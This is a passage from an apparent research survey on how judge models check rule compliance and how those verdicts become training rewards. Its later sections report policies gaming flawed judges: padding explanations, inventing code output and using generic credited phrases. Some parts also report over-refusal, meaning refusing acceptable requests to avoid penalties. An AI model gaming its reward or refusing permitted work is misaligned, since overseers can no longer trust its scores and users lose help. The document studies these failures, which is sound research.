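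*BMMS* (2026) had three judge models check GPT-4o's responses to 40 test prompts for violations of hard constraints in OpenAI's specification. The judges found violations in 14, 9 and 17 of the responses. Forty prompts are too few to estimate GPT-4o's general behaviour, but the judges scored identical responses, so the differences between their counts come entirely from the judging. *SpecEval* (2025) found that some judges are consistently stricter than others. Gemini 2.0 Flash was lenient with nearly every model and specification, GPT-4.1 was the strictest, and two judges' scores for the same model and specification could differ by more than 0.09.

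How a developer combines the judges' verdicts matters even more. Each pair of Zhang and colleagues' judges agreed on about 70% of responses. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Among the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed in 9.7% when judged by majority vote and in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

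When judges disagree about whether some responses break a rule, the violation rate can be reported as a range. Suppose three judges agree that 30 of 1,000 responses break a rule and that 900 keep it, but split on the other 70. The violation rate is then between 3% and 10%, depending on how the rule is read. Testing another 10,000 responses would make both ends of the range more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them.

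### Reducing disagreement with instructions and rewriting

He and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges that return verdict y. With five judges and a yes/no verdict, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers used five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters as judges and took their scenarios from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the five rules with the most disagreement, the researchers gave the judges twelve different instructions for interpreting the rules, each adapted from a principle that courts use. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations, without an instruction and with whichever instruction worked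 best.

| Rule (shortened) | No instruction | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the disagreement. But disagreement on the equality rule was still as high as if one judge had dissented in three out of four conversations. The best instruction also differed between rules, and He and colleagues identified it using the same conversations that produced these figures, so a developer who had to choose an instruction in advance might do worse. For the rule on human control, asking judges to follow the rule's purpose left disagreement slightly higher,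 at 0.66.

Rewriting the rules seemed to work much better. He and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model to rewrite rules, basing 80% of the reward on agreement between interpretations and 20% on closeness to the original wording. The best rewrites of five rules lowered entropy by 72% to 95%. Rewriting "Minimize overall threats to humanity" as an instruction to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered its entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

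The rewriting figures, however, come from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation under all twelve instructions. A rule can look stable on that test even if different models disagree about it. The clearest example is the equality rule, which split the five models in 94% of conversations, although changing the instruction hardly changed Qwen2.5-32B's judgments. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewriting would make different judges agree more.

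Some of the gain may also come from weakening the rules. One rewrite changed a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture into a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A recipe for lentil soup clearly satisfies the new rule, but it is debatable whether it satisfies the old one. The researchers asked seven people whether the rewrites had substantially changed the meaning, and most thought that this one had not. A simpler method, which prompted an untrained model for rewrites, did worse on this check. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement for at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, which is why He and colleagues warn that consistency doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author wanted.

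### Reducing disagreement with longer definitions

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) kept the concepts and gave them much longer definitions. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells protection for AI systems and needs consistent labels for harmful content. Their "constitution" for harassment is more than 300 lines long, with required elements, a decision procedure, exclusions and worked examples. Judges label the whole conversation twice, once for intent (whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm) and once for content (whether harmful material appeared).

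The study compared five models with Claude Opus 4.6 on WildChat conversations, first using a one-paragraph definition and then the full constitution. The table shows disagreements about intent per 1,000 conversations for two of the models.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Mini, paragraph | GPT-5.4 Mini, constitution | GPT-5.4 Nano, paragraph | GPT-5.4 Nano, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 | 40.4 | 5.9 |
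| Non-violent crime | 7.2 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 |
| Hate speech | 2.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

The drop from 22.9 to 0.4 is the paper's headline 57-fold reduction, and it is the largest. For GPT-5.4 Mini on non-violent crime, the reduction is less than threefold and the margins of error overlap. Berlin and Swanda attribute the gains to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility aimed at the AI itself. Those exclusions also make the category smaller. Some categories have very few positive conversations (only 16 for harassment), so most of the agreement is on conversations that contain nothing harmful.

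Three models also agreed with each other more often than three people given the same document did. On 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of safety tests, the people disagreed about non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases and the models in 8.4%. For harassment the figures were close, at 4.3% and 3.8%. Cisco has withheld the constitutions because they describe harmful behaviour in detail. Outsiders can therefore copy the method but can't check these definitions.

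### Does agreement hide a real dispute?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement as a defect. Some terms have several legitimate meanings, and when a judge model picks one, it settles a question that people would otherwise have argued over. They call this ambiguity collapse. Courts also have to settle such questions, such as whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a ban on vehicles in a park, but they give reasons and the loser can appeal. Judge models usually provide neither reasons nor a way to appeal.

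They apply this to He and colleagues' results, arguing that when models disagree about "humanity's benefit" in more than 85% of conversations, the rule has left a moral choice to the model. If the models had all agreed, that choice would remain but be harder to notice, which might be worse. Longer definitions only partly answer the objection. They can specify which meaning of "harmful" applies, but some content will still be borderline under that meaning.

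The objection is strongest when the disagreement comes from defensible readings, which entropy does not distinguish from mistakes. Berlin and Swanda found many mistakes. Some human annotators filed a conversation under one category and ignored the others that also applied. GPT-5.4 Nano based labels on harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed. Correcting such errors does not hide a real dispute. But they also examined a sample of the 191 disagreements that remained among the three strongest models, and most were genuinely ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a human adjudicator could decide only by bringing in a view of how suspicious to be of the user.

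The figure for "humanity's benefit" is also weaker evidence of moral disagreement than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest. Many WildChat conversations are everyday requests. Judges who agree on what benefits humanity may still split on whether help with a spreadsheet shows "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", because they can't tell whether the rule applies.

To train a model on a rule, a developer has to choose an interpretation of it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often settle on one to be useful. A company can reasonably decide what its own filter blocks, but it has a weaker claim to decide what "biased" or "legitimate" means for everyone who uses its model, especially in a document those users can't read.

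### Passing disagreement to people

Disagreements between judges can show a developer where a human decision is needed. Berlin and Swanda trace each disagreement to a section of the constitution, have a model draft a change, and ask a person to accept, alter or reject it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method from Dave Wilner in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy.

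Dussert, an independent researcher, would do this while a system is in use. Several judges score each response, and the system asks for human arbitration if their scores vary by more than a set amount. Dussert leaves testing this signal to future work, but the judges she did test were unreliable. Four small models matched the labels for 49 annotated cases between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Such judges would often disagree because one of them had made a mistake. They could also agree on a wrong verdict, particularly if they come from the same family of models, and the system would then not ask for arbitration.

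Human review also has limits. Cisco's annotators disagreed on nearly a third of the non-violent crime cases even with the full definition, so another opinion may not resolve the disagreement unless the reviewer has the authority to decide what the rule means. There can also be too many cases to review. If a developer sent every split verdict on the equality rule to a person, 94% of conversations would need review, and rewriting or dropping the rule would make more sense.

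## Turning rule satisfaction into a loss or a reward

After deciding what a rule means and how to check it, a developer has to use the result of the check to train the model. For a rule in formal logic, the developer can compute the probability that the model keeps it and train on that probability directly. For most other rules, the developer makes the judge's verdict part of a reward and has to decide whether a good answer can make up for a violation.

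### A loss for rules in logic

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train models to keep rules such as "if a daffodil is a flower, then a daffodil is mortal". They ask the model about each statement separately and read off the probability that it answers "yes". The loss, known as the semantic loss, is

loss = −log P(the rule holds)

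Call the two statements A and B, and suppose the model gives P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.6. If the two answers are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| A | B | Probability | Does "if A then B" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |

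The rule holds with probability 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the loss is −log 0.64 = 0.45. (Without independence, the same P(A) and P(B) would allow anything from 0.60 to 0.70.)

The loss equals −log(1 − P(A)(1 − P(B))), so training can lower it by raising P(B) or by lowering P(A). Its slope is −1.41 in P(B) and +0.63 in P(A), so a training step mostly raises the probability that daffodils are mortal, but it also lowers the probability that they are flowers. A model that gave A a probability of 0 would have a loss of 0 whatever probability it gave B. When A is known to be true, Calanzone and colleagues add it to the rule. Only the first row then counts, the loss becomes −log 0.54 = 0.62, and training raises both probabilities.

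The number of rows in a rule's truth table grows exponentially with the number of statements in the rule, so Calanzone and colleagues use a compiler to turn each rule into a compact circuit. Compiling a rule and computing its loss takes about 2.5 milliseconds in total on their main dataset.

They first tested the loss on Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They trained it on facts about seven things and tested it on facts about 85. Before training, when the model accepted the "if" part of a rule, it also accepted the "then" part 83% of the time. An external solver that changes answers to remove contradictions raised this to 91%, and the semantic loss raised it to 99%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 72%. About 90% of the facts in the dataset were false, and the fine-tuned model had learned to answer "false" to almost everything. Both methods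 reached 98% when they could also train on most of the facts that the rules imply, so the semantic loss helps most when labelled facts are scarce.

Llama-2-7B's consistency depended heavily on which rules it was trained on. Training on implications alone raised its consistency on implications from 0.45 to 0.99 but lowered its consistency on negations from 0.34 to 0.01, which means it gave the same verdict on nearly every statement and its opposite. Training on both kinds of rule gave 0.76 on implications and 0.82 on negations. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 52 to 62 (lower is better).

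This loss only covers rules that combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". The developer also has to know the rules in advance and get them right. Rules such as "Answer in at most 100 words" and "do not give regulated advice" are different because they apply to the text the model writes, not to its answers to factual questions. A model could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a reply would be regulated advice and still write that reply.

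In principle, the same formula applies to written responses, but the probability of keeping the rule is then a sum over every response the model could write, which no compiler can handle. The developer can instead use reinforcement learning and give a reward of 1 to each sampled response that keeps the rule. This works with any rule that a program or judge can check.

### Training on rules in plain language

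DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot it presented in 2022, using human judgments of whether its replies broke written rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepMind collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations and trained a second reward model that takes a rule as input and detects likely violations of it.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced the same year, replaced many of the human judgments with a model's. After the critique and revision stage described earlier, a model compares pairs of responses according to a written principle, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. They add that a set of rules can lose detail when a developer converts it into comparisons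 and then into a reward model.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches the policy the text of the rules. A model first answers prompts that include the safety specification, reasoning about which parts apply. A judge model that is also given the specification selects the best examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the policy on those examples with the specification removed from the prompts, so the policy has to recall the relevant rules in its reasoning. Finally, OpenAI trains the policy with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that is given the specification.

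Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents on how their models should behave, and some information about how they use them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude models use it to produce training data, including conversations where it might be relevant, responses that follow it and rankings of possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the company's Model Spec a "north star" towards which it keeps adjusting its systems, and presents tests of how well models follow it.

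These descriptions don't specify how heavily training penalizes a violation. For example, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution contains hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Training could rank every response that breaks the ban below every response that keeps it, or it could treat the ban as one consideration among several. Research papers are more explicit about such choices.

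### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to change a model's safety behaviour without collecting new human rankings each time. Human rankings had also caused problems. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

The Rule-Based Rewards method breaks the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgemental". Rules then rank combinations of these propositions. If a user asks for help with a crime, the ideal response refuses without judging the user, a judgemental refusal is worse, and a response that helps is unacceptable.

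A grader model reads the response and gives the probability that each proposition is true. Call these probabilities φ₁, φ₂ and so on. (The method also uses the probability that the response falls into each class, such as "ideal".) The total reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

where the helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model. To find the weights wᵢ, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them using the rules. For each pair where response a should rank above response b, the loss is

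max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

This loss, called a hinge loss, is zero when a scores at least 1 higher than b. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2.0 for detailed burglary instructions and 0.5 for a refusal. With all weights at zero, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. The loss falls to zero only if the weighted propositions add at least 2.5 more to the refusal than to the instructions.

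Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on helpfulness alone and with training on human safety rankings. For the first two columns of results, members of the research team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. The last column uses Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, on unsafe requests from WildChat.

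| Training | Safe, human review | Did not over-refuse, human review | Safe, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The model trained on human rankings was safer, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 3% for Rule-Based Rewards. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the rules, because the human rankings were hard to get right. They initially contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the first model trained on them refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. The researchers had to repair the rankings.

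The results also depended on the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused acceptable requests more often, so a safety score alone would not have shown the effect of a poor grader.

Rule-Based Rewards still add a weighted rule score to the helpfulness reward. The fitted weights are large enough to rank allowed responses above forbidden ones in the fitting data. If the policy later produces a forbidden response with a much higher helpfulness reward than any response in that data, its total reward could exceed that of an allowed response.

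### When a good answer outweighs a violation

The same problem is easier to see in a rubric reward, where the weights are explicit. Written as a formula, the rubric reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use is

R = [Σ over positive weights of wₖgₖ + Σ over negative weights of |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ|wₖ|

where gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds and 0 otherwise. The response therefore earns |wₖ| for avoiding something with a negative weight.

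Suppose a rubric has weights 5, 3, 2 and −4, where the last criterion is the prohibited behavior "reveals another customer's address". Their absolute values add up to 14. A response that meets all three positive criteria but reveals the address scores (5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/14 = 10/14, or 0.71. A response that meets only the first criterion and keeps the address private scores (5 + 4)/14 = 9/14, or 0.64. In a GRPO group containing just these two responses, training would make the one that reveals the address more likely.

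If the developer raises the weight of the prohibition above 5, the plainer response scores higher than the thorough one. But a response that keeps the address private and meets none of the positive criteria would still score below the thorough one unless the weight is above 10. Each new positive criterion raises the weight needed to guarantee that breaking the rule never earns a higher score than following it. The formula lets a good enough answer make up for a violation, which suits a rule like "avoid jargon" but not one about private addresses.

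The experiments in Mahmoud and colleagues' paper can't show how often this happens, because all the weights in their datasets were positive.

### Vetoes

A veto sets the whole reward to zero if the response breaks the rule, however many positive criteria it meets. With a veto, the thorough response above scores 0 and the plainer one still scores 9/14.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a veto to a rubric reward for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores if the response fails no essential criterion and partly satisfies at most one, and zero otherwise. A second veto removes the reward from responses that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

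The drawback of a veto is that a response that breaks the rule in one sentence gets the same zero as one that breaks it throughout. The policy also learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every response breaks the rule, so a veto provides the least training signal to a model that rarely keeps the rule.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, got poor results with a veto in simulated driving. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan a car's route, using a benchmark whose score becomes zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. When they used this score directly as the GRPO reward, the average score on real road scenes fell from 0.651 to 0.612. The car made more progress along its route, but the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3%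 to 89.7%. Planning a route is different from writing a reply, so this result is only a warning that training on a veto can make the forbidden behaviour more common.

### A limit with an adjustable penalty

Another approach is to set a limit on violations and let training find the penalty that enforces it:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average violations ≤ limit

The usual way to solve this is to subtract a penalty from the reward, multiplied by a number λ called the Lagrange multiplier:

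reward = helpfulness − λ × violation

During training, λ changes along with the policy:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured violation rate − limit))

The penalty rises while the model breaks the rule more often than the limit allows, and falls once violations drop below it, so training can focus on helpfulness again.

If the rubric's positive weights measure helpfulness, the thorough response gets 10 points and the plainer one 5. Suppose λ starts at 4, the limit is 1%, the measured violation rate is 6% and the step size is 10. Each update adds 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5 to λ. If the violation rate stays the same, λ reaches 5.5 after three updates, and the plainer response scores higher.

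| Reward | Thorough response that breaks the rule | Plainer response that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.64 |
| Multiplier at 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Multiplier at 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and on labels marking each response safe or unsafe. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

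After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round used new human labels, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

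Dai and colleagues' comparison with seven fixed penalties, ranging from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the multiplier. Very low penalties made the model more helpful but less harmless, and very high ones did the reverse. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the results below those of Safe RLHF. In theory, an adjustable penalty shouldn't have much advantage over the best fixed one, because if λ settles at some value, the final policy is also optimal for a penalty fixed at that value. The practical benefit is that the developer chooses a limit instead of searching for the right penalty.

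### Averages and allowances

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that it applied to every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead. The average can meet the limit even when some responses are seriously harmful. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero.

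Girgis and colleagues avoid this by giving each response a cost of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit applies directly to the violation rate. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of some abstention penalties. They found that, because of this division, raising the multiplier for one rule also changes the effective weight of the others. They therefore standardise the main reward and each violation signal separately within the group before combining them.

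In the driving test, this version raised the benchmark's score from 0.651 to 0.774 and the share of scenes in which the car stayed in the drivable area from 78.9% to 92.8%. The multiplier reduced violations but missed the 99% target. Progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796.

Girgis and colleagues also tested the method on language models solving school maths problems. Shorter answers received a higher reward, while correctness and the required format were constraints. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 88.7% of answers were correct and the average length was 257 tokens. Answers from an earlier method without adjustable multipliers averaged 127 tokens, but 76.8% were correct. A version of PPO with multipliers had a similar share of correct answers (89.1%), but its answers were longer.

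A limit on violations also works as an allowance. In a small grid world where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1% for each kind of violation. As the multipliers adjusted, violations rose towards the limit, which the researchers describe as the policy using its available budget. That is reasonable for low batteries or long-winded replies, but for private addresses it means training a model to reveal an address in one of every hundred replies if doing so makes the replies more helpful. The violations could also all occur on one kind of request, where the model would break the rule far more than 1% of the time.

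Later work tries to give stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and builds on it to provide one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the instability that arises because the policy and the multiplier keep reacting to each other. This matters because developers deploy the last version of the model, which may not be the most stable one. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training, not only the final one, to satisfy the constraints, which is important if the model can affect real systems while it is still learning. All these guarantees apply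 to the measured cost, so they depend on how accurately the judge or cost model measures it.

### What a mistaken verdict costs

A judge's mistakes about violations change the reward more under a veto than under the weighted sum. If a response meets all three positive criteria and keeps the address private, but the judge mistakenly finds a violation, the reward falls from 1 to 0.71 under the sum and from 1 to 0 under the veto. If the judge misses a real violation in the thorough response, the reward rises from 0.71 to 1 under the sum and from 0 to 1 under the veto.

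A veto may still be the better choice. If the judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the responses that comply, then under a veto the thorough response that breaks the rule earns 0.10 on average, and the plainer one that keeps it earns 0.95 × 0.64 = 0.61. The weighted sum gives a higher reward to the response that breaks the rule, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

If ten rules each act as a veto, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a flawless response loses its entire reward 40% of the time. A short refusal may set off fewer false alarms, so the policy can gain by refusing. A developer could reserve vetoes for a few serious rules that the judge checks reliably and use weights for the rest.

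With a multiplier, a single false alarm costs λ, but errors also affect λ itself. The measured violation rate is

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the limit is 1% and the judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant responses. A policy that never breaks the rule then has a measured violation rate of 2%, so λ keeps rising. The policy can reduce the measured rate only by avoiding whatever the judge mistakes for a violation, even when that content is useful. If the judge never flags compliant responses but misses half of all violations, a true rate of 2% is measured as 1%, and λ stops rising too early.

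Error rates of this size are realistic. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the more accurate judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared, wrongly marked a criterion as failed in 2.4% of all its judgements on science responses. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Human reviewers still found few harmful responses from the final model, so a cost model with many errors can improve a policy, but it is much less suitable for enforcing a limit of 1%.

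Standardising each signal separately, as Girgis and colleagues do, can produce a large penalty for an isolated false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags one of eight responses and passes the others, the flagged response has a standardised violation score of 2.65, and its advantage falls by 2.65λ. This score is higher when violations are rarer in the group.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can adjust the limit. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a true violation rate of 1% produces a measured rate of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%, so the developer would set the limit there. But this adjustment assumes that the error rates stay the same while the policy learns which responses the judge passes.

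## How optimisation exploits errors in judging rules

A judge's error rate depends on the responses it grades, and training changes those responses. Suppose a rule requires replies to explain when to seek urgent care, and the judge wrongly passes any reply that contains "see a doctor if you are worried". Before training, 2% of replies contain the phrase without a proper explanation, so the judge looks 98% accurate. In a GRPO group of eight where only one reply passes, that reply has an advantage of 2.65 whether it explains anything or just contains the phrase. The phrase is easier to write than the explanation, so it becomes more common during training. If 60% of replies end up with the phrase and no explanation, the judge's error rate is 60%, although its verdict on any particular text hasn't changed.

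### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors, which flipped verdicts regardless of the response, only slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

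Wrong answers that the checker accepted did more damage when the model could learn to produce them. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly 100% of wrong answers (its false-positive rate). Almost every response then earned the full reward, and accuracy stopped improving.

In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and then solved the problem mostly correctly. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the resulting accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the initial false-positive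 rate was very low. One error pattern caused a collapse, while another with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

Judges with naturally occurring errors can fail in the same way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge gave credit for generic openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, the share of wrong answers caught by a checker without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. That result compares different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much audits on fixed responses understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

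In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite the features of the request that decided the outcome, and a program could compute exactly which ones did. The researchers trained the model against deliberately flawed judges. One judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to decide the outcome, so it did not penalise extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three decided the outcome. The flawed judge's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

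Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each judge's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two responses, with ties counting as half. They used texts written for this test, including padded ones. The selection error was 21% for the judge that ignored padding and 31% for one that misread 30% of the features at random, yet random misreading only weakened learning. By contrast, the judge that ignored padding tended to score explanations too high, and the model could easily produce more of the padding that it overrated. Together with a short trial run, the size and direction of the selection error predicted which kind of failure would occur, but not how much damage it would do. The evidence comes from one narrow task and small models.

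### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric reward can fail. In a judge failure, the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by passing a reply that names a drug but not the safe dose the criterion asks for. A better judge helps with these failures but not with rubric omissions, where the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. For example, a reply could name the dose, meet every other criterion and still make three false claims that no criterion penalises.

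They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using the rubric reward described earlier. In each domain, one run used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as its judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses to 300 test prompts using the same rubrics, but its grades did not influence training.

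To measure judge failure, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that only two of the three panel models reject doesn't count as exploited, which makes the measure conservative.

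The table compares the judges' errors before training, measured against the panel's majority verdict, with the exploitation rate during training.

| Judge and domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
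| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The paper's "false-positive" and "false-negative" rates are shares of all judgements, since in each row they and the agreement rate add up to 100%, apart from rounding. A conventional false-positive rate would be higher. For example, if the panel rejected 60% of the science criteria, GPT-4o-mini would be passing 19.8/60, or 33%, of the criteria it should reject.

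Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as GPT-OSS-120B and nearly four times as many science criteria. During training, the runs with GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as those with GPT-OSS-120B. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the training count includes only new credits that the whole panel rejects, but they suggest that training widened the gap between the judges.

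The exploitation rate can also rise because the model stops making real improvements. Once the judge credits a criterion at every checkpoint, that criterion no longer counts as new, and the remaining new credits may be mostly mistakes. The panel's scores partly fit this explanation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising to the end, so a developer watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

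With the weak medical judge, the exploitation rate for larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, diverged between the judges in the same way. Under the weak judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). Under the strong judge, the score ended at 0.316.

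### Which mistakes the judges made

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts only some of them. In one case, the criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, and the judge passed a response that just gave several relevant examples.
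- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The judge fills in something that the response never says. In one case, it found a recommendation and passed the criterion, which also required the reason for the recommendation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related concept or the right general topic. One rubric asks for the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge making this mistake would pass a response that only says blood volume increases.

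The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and stayed stable throughout training. Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent these mistakes, because the grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might work better, though the experiments didn't test this.

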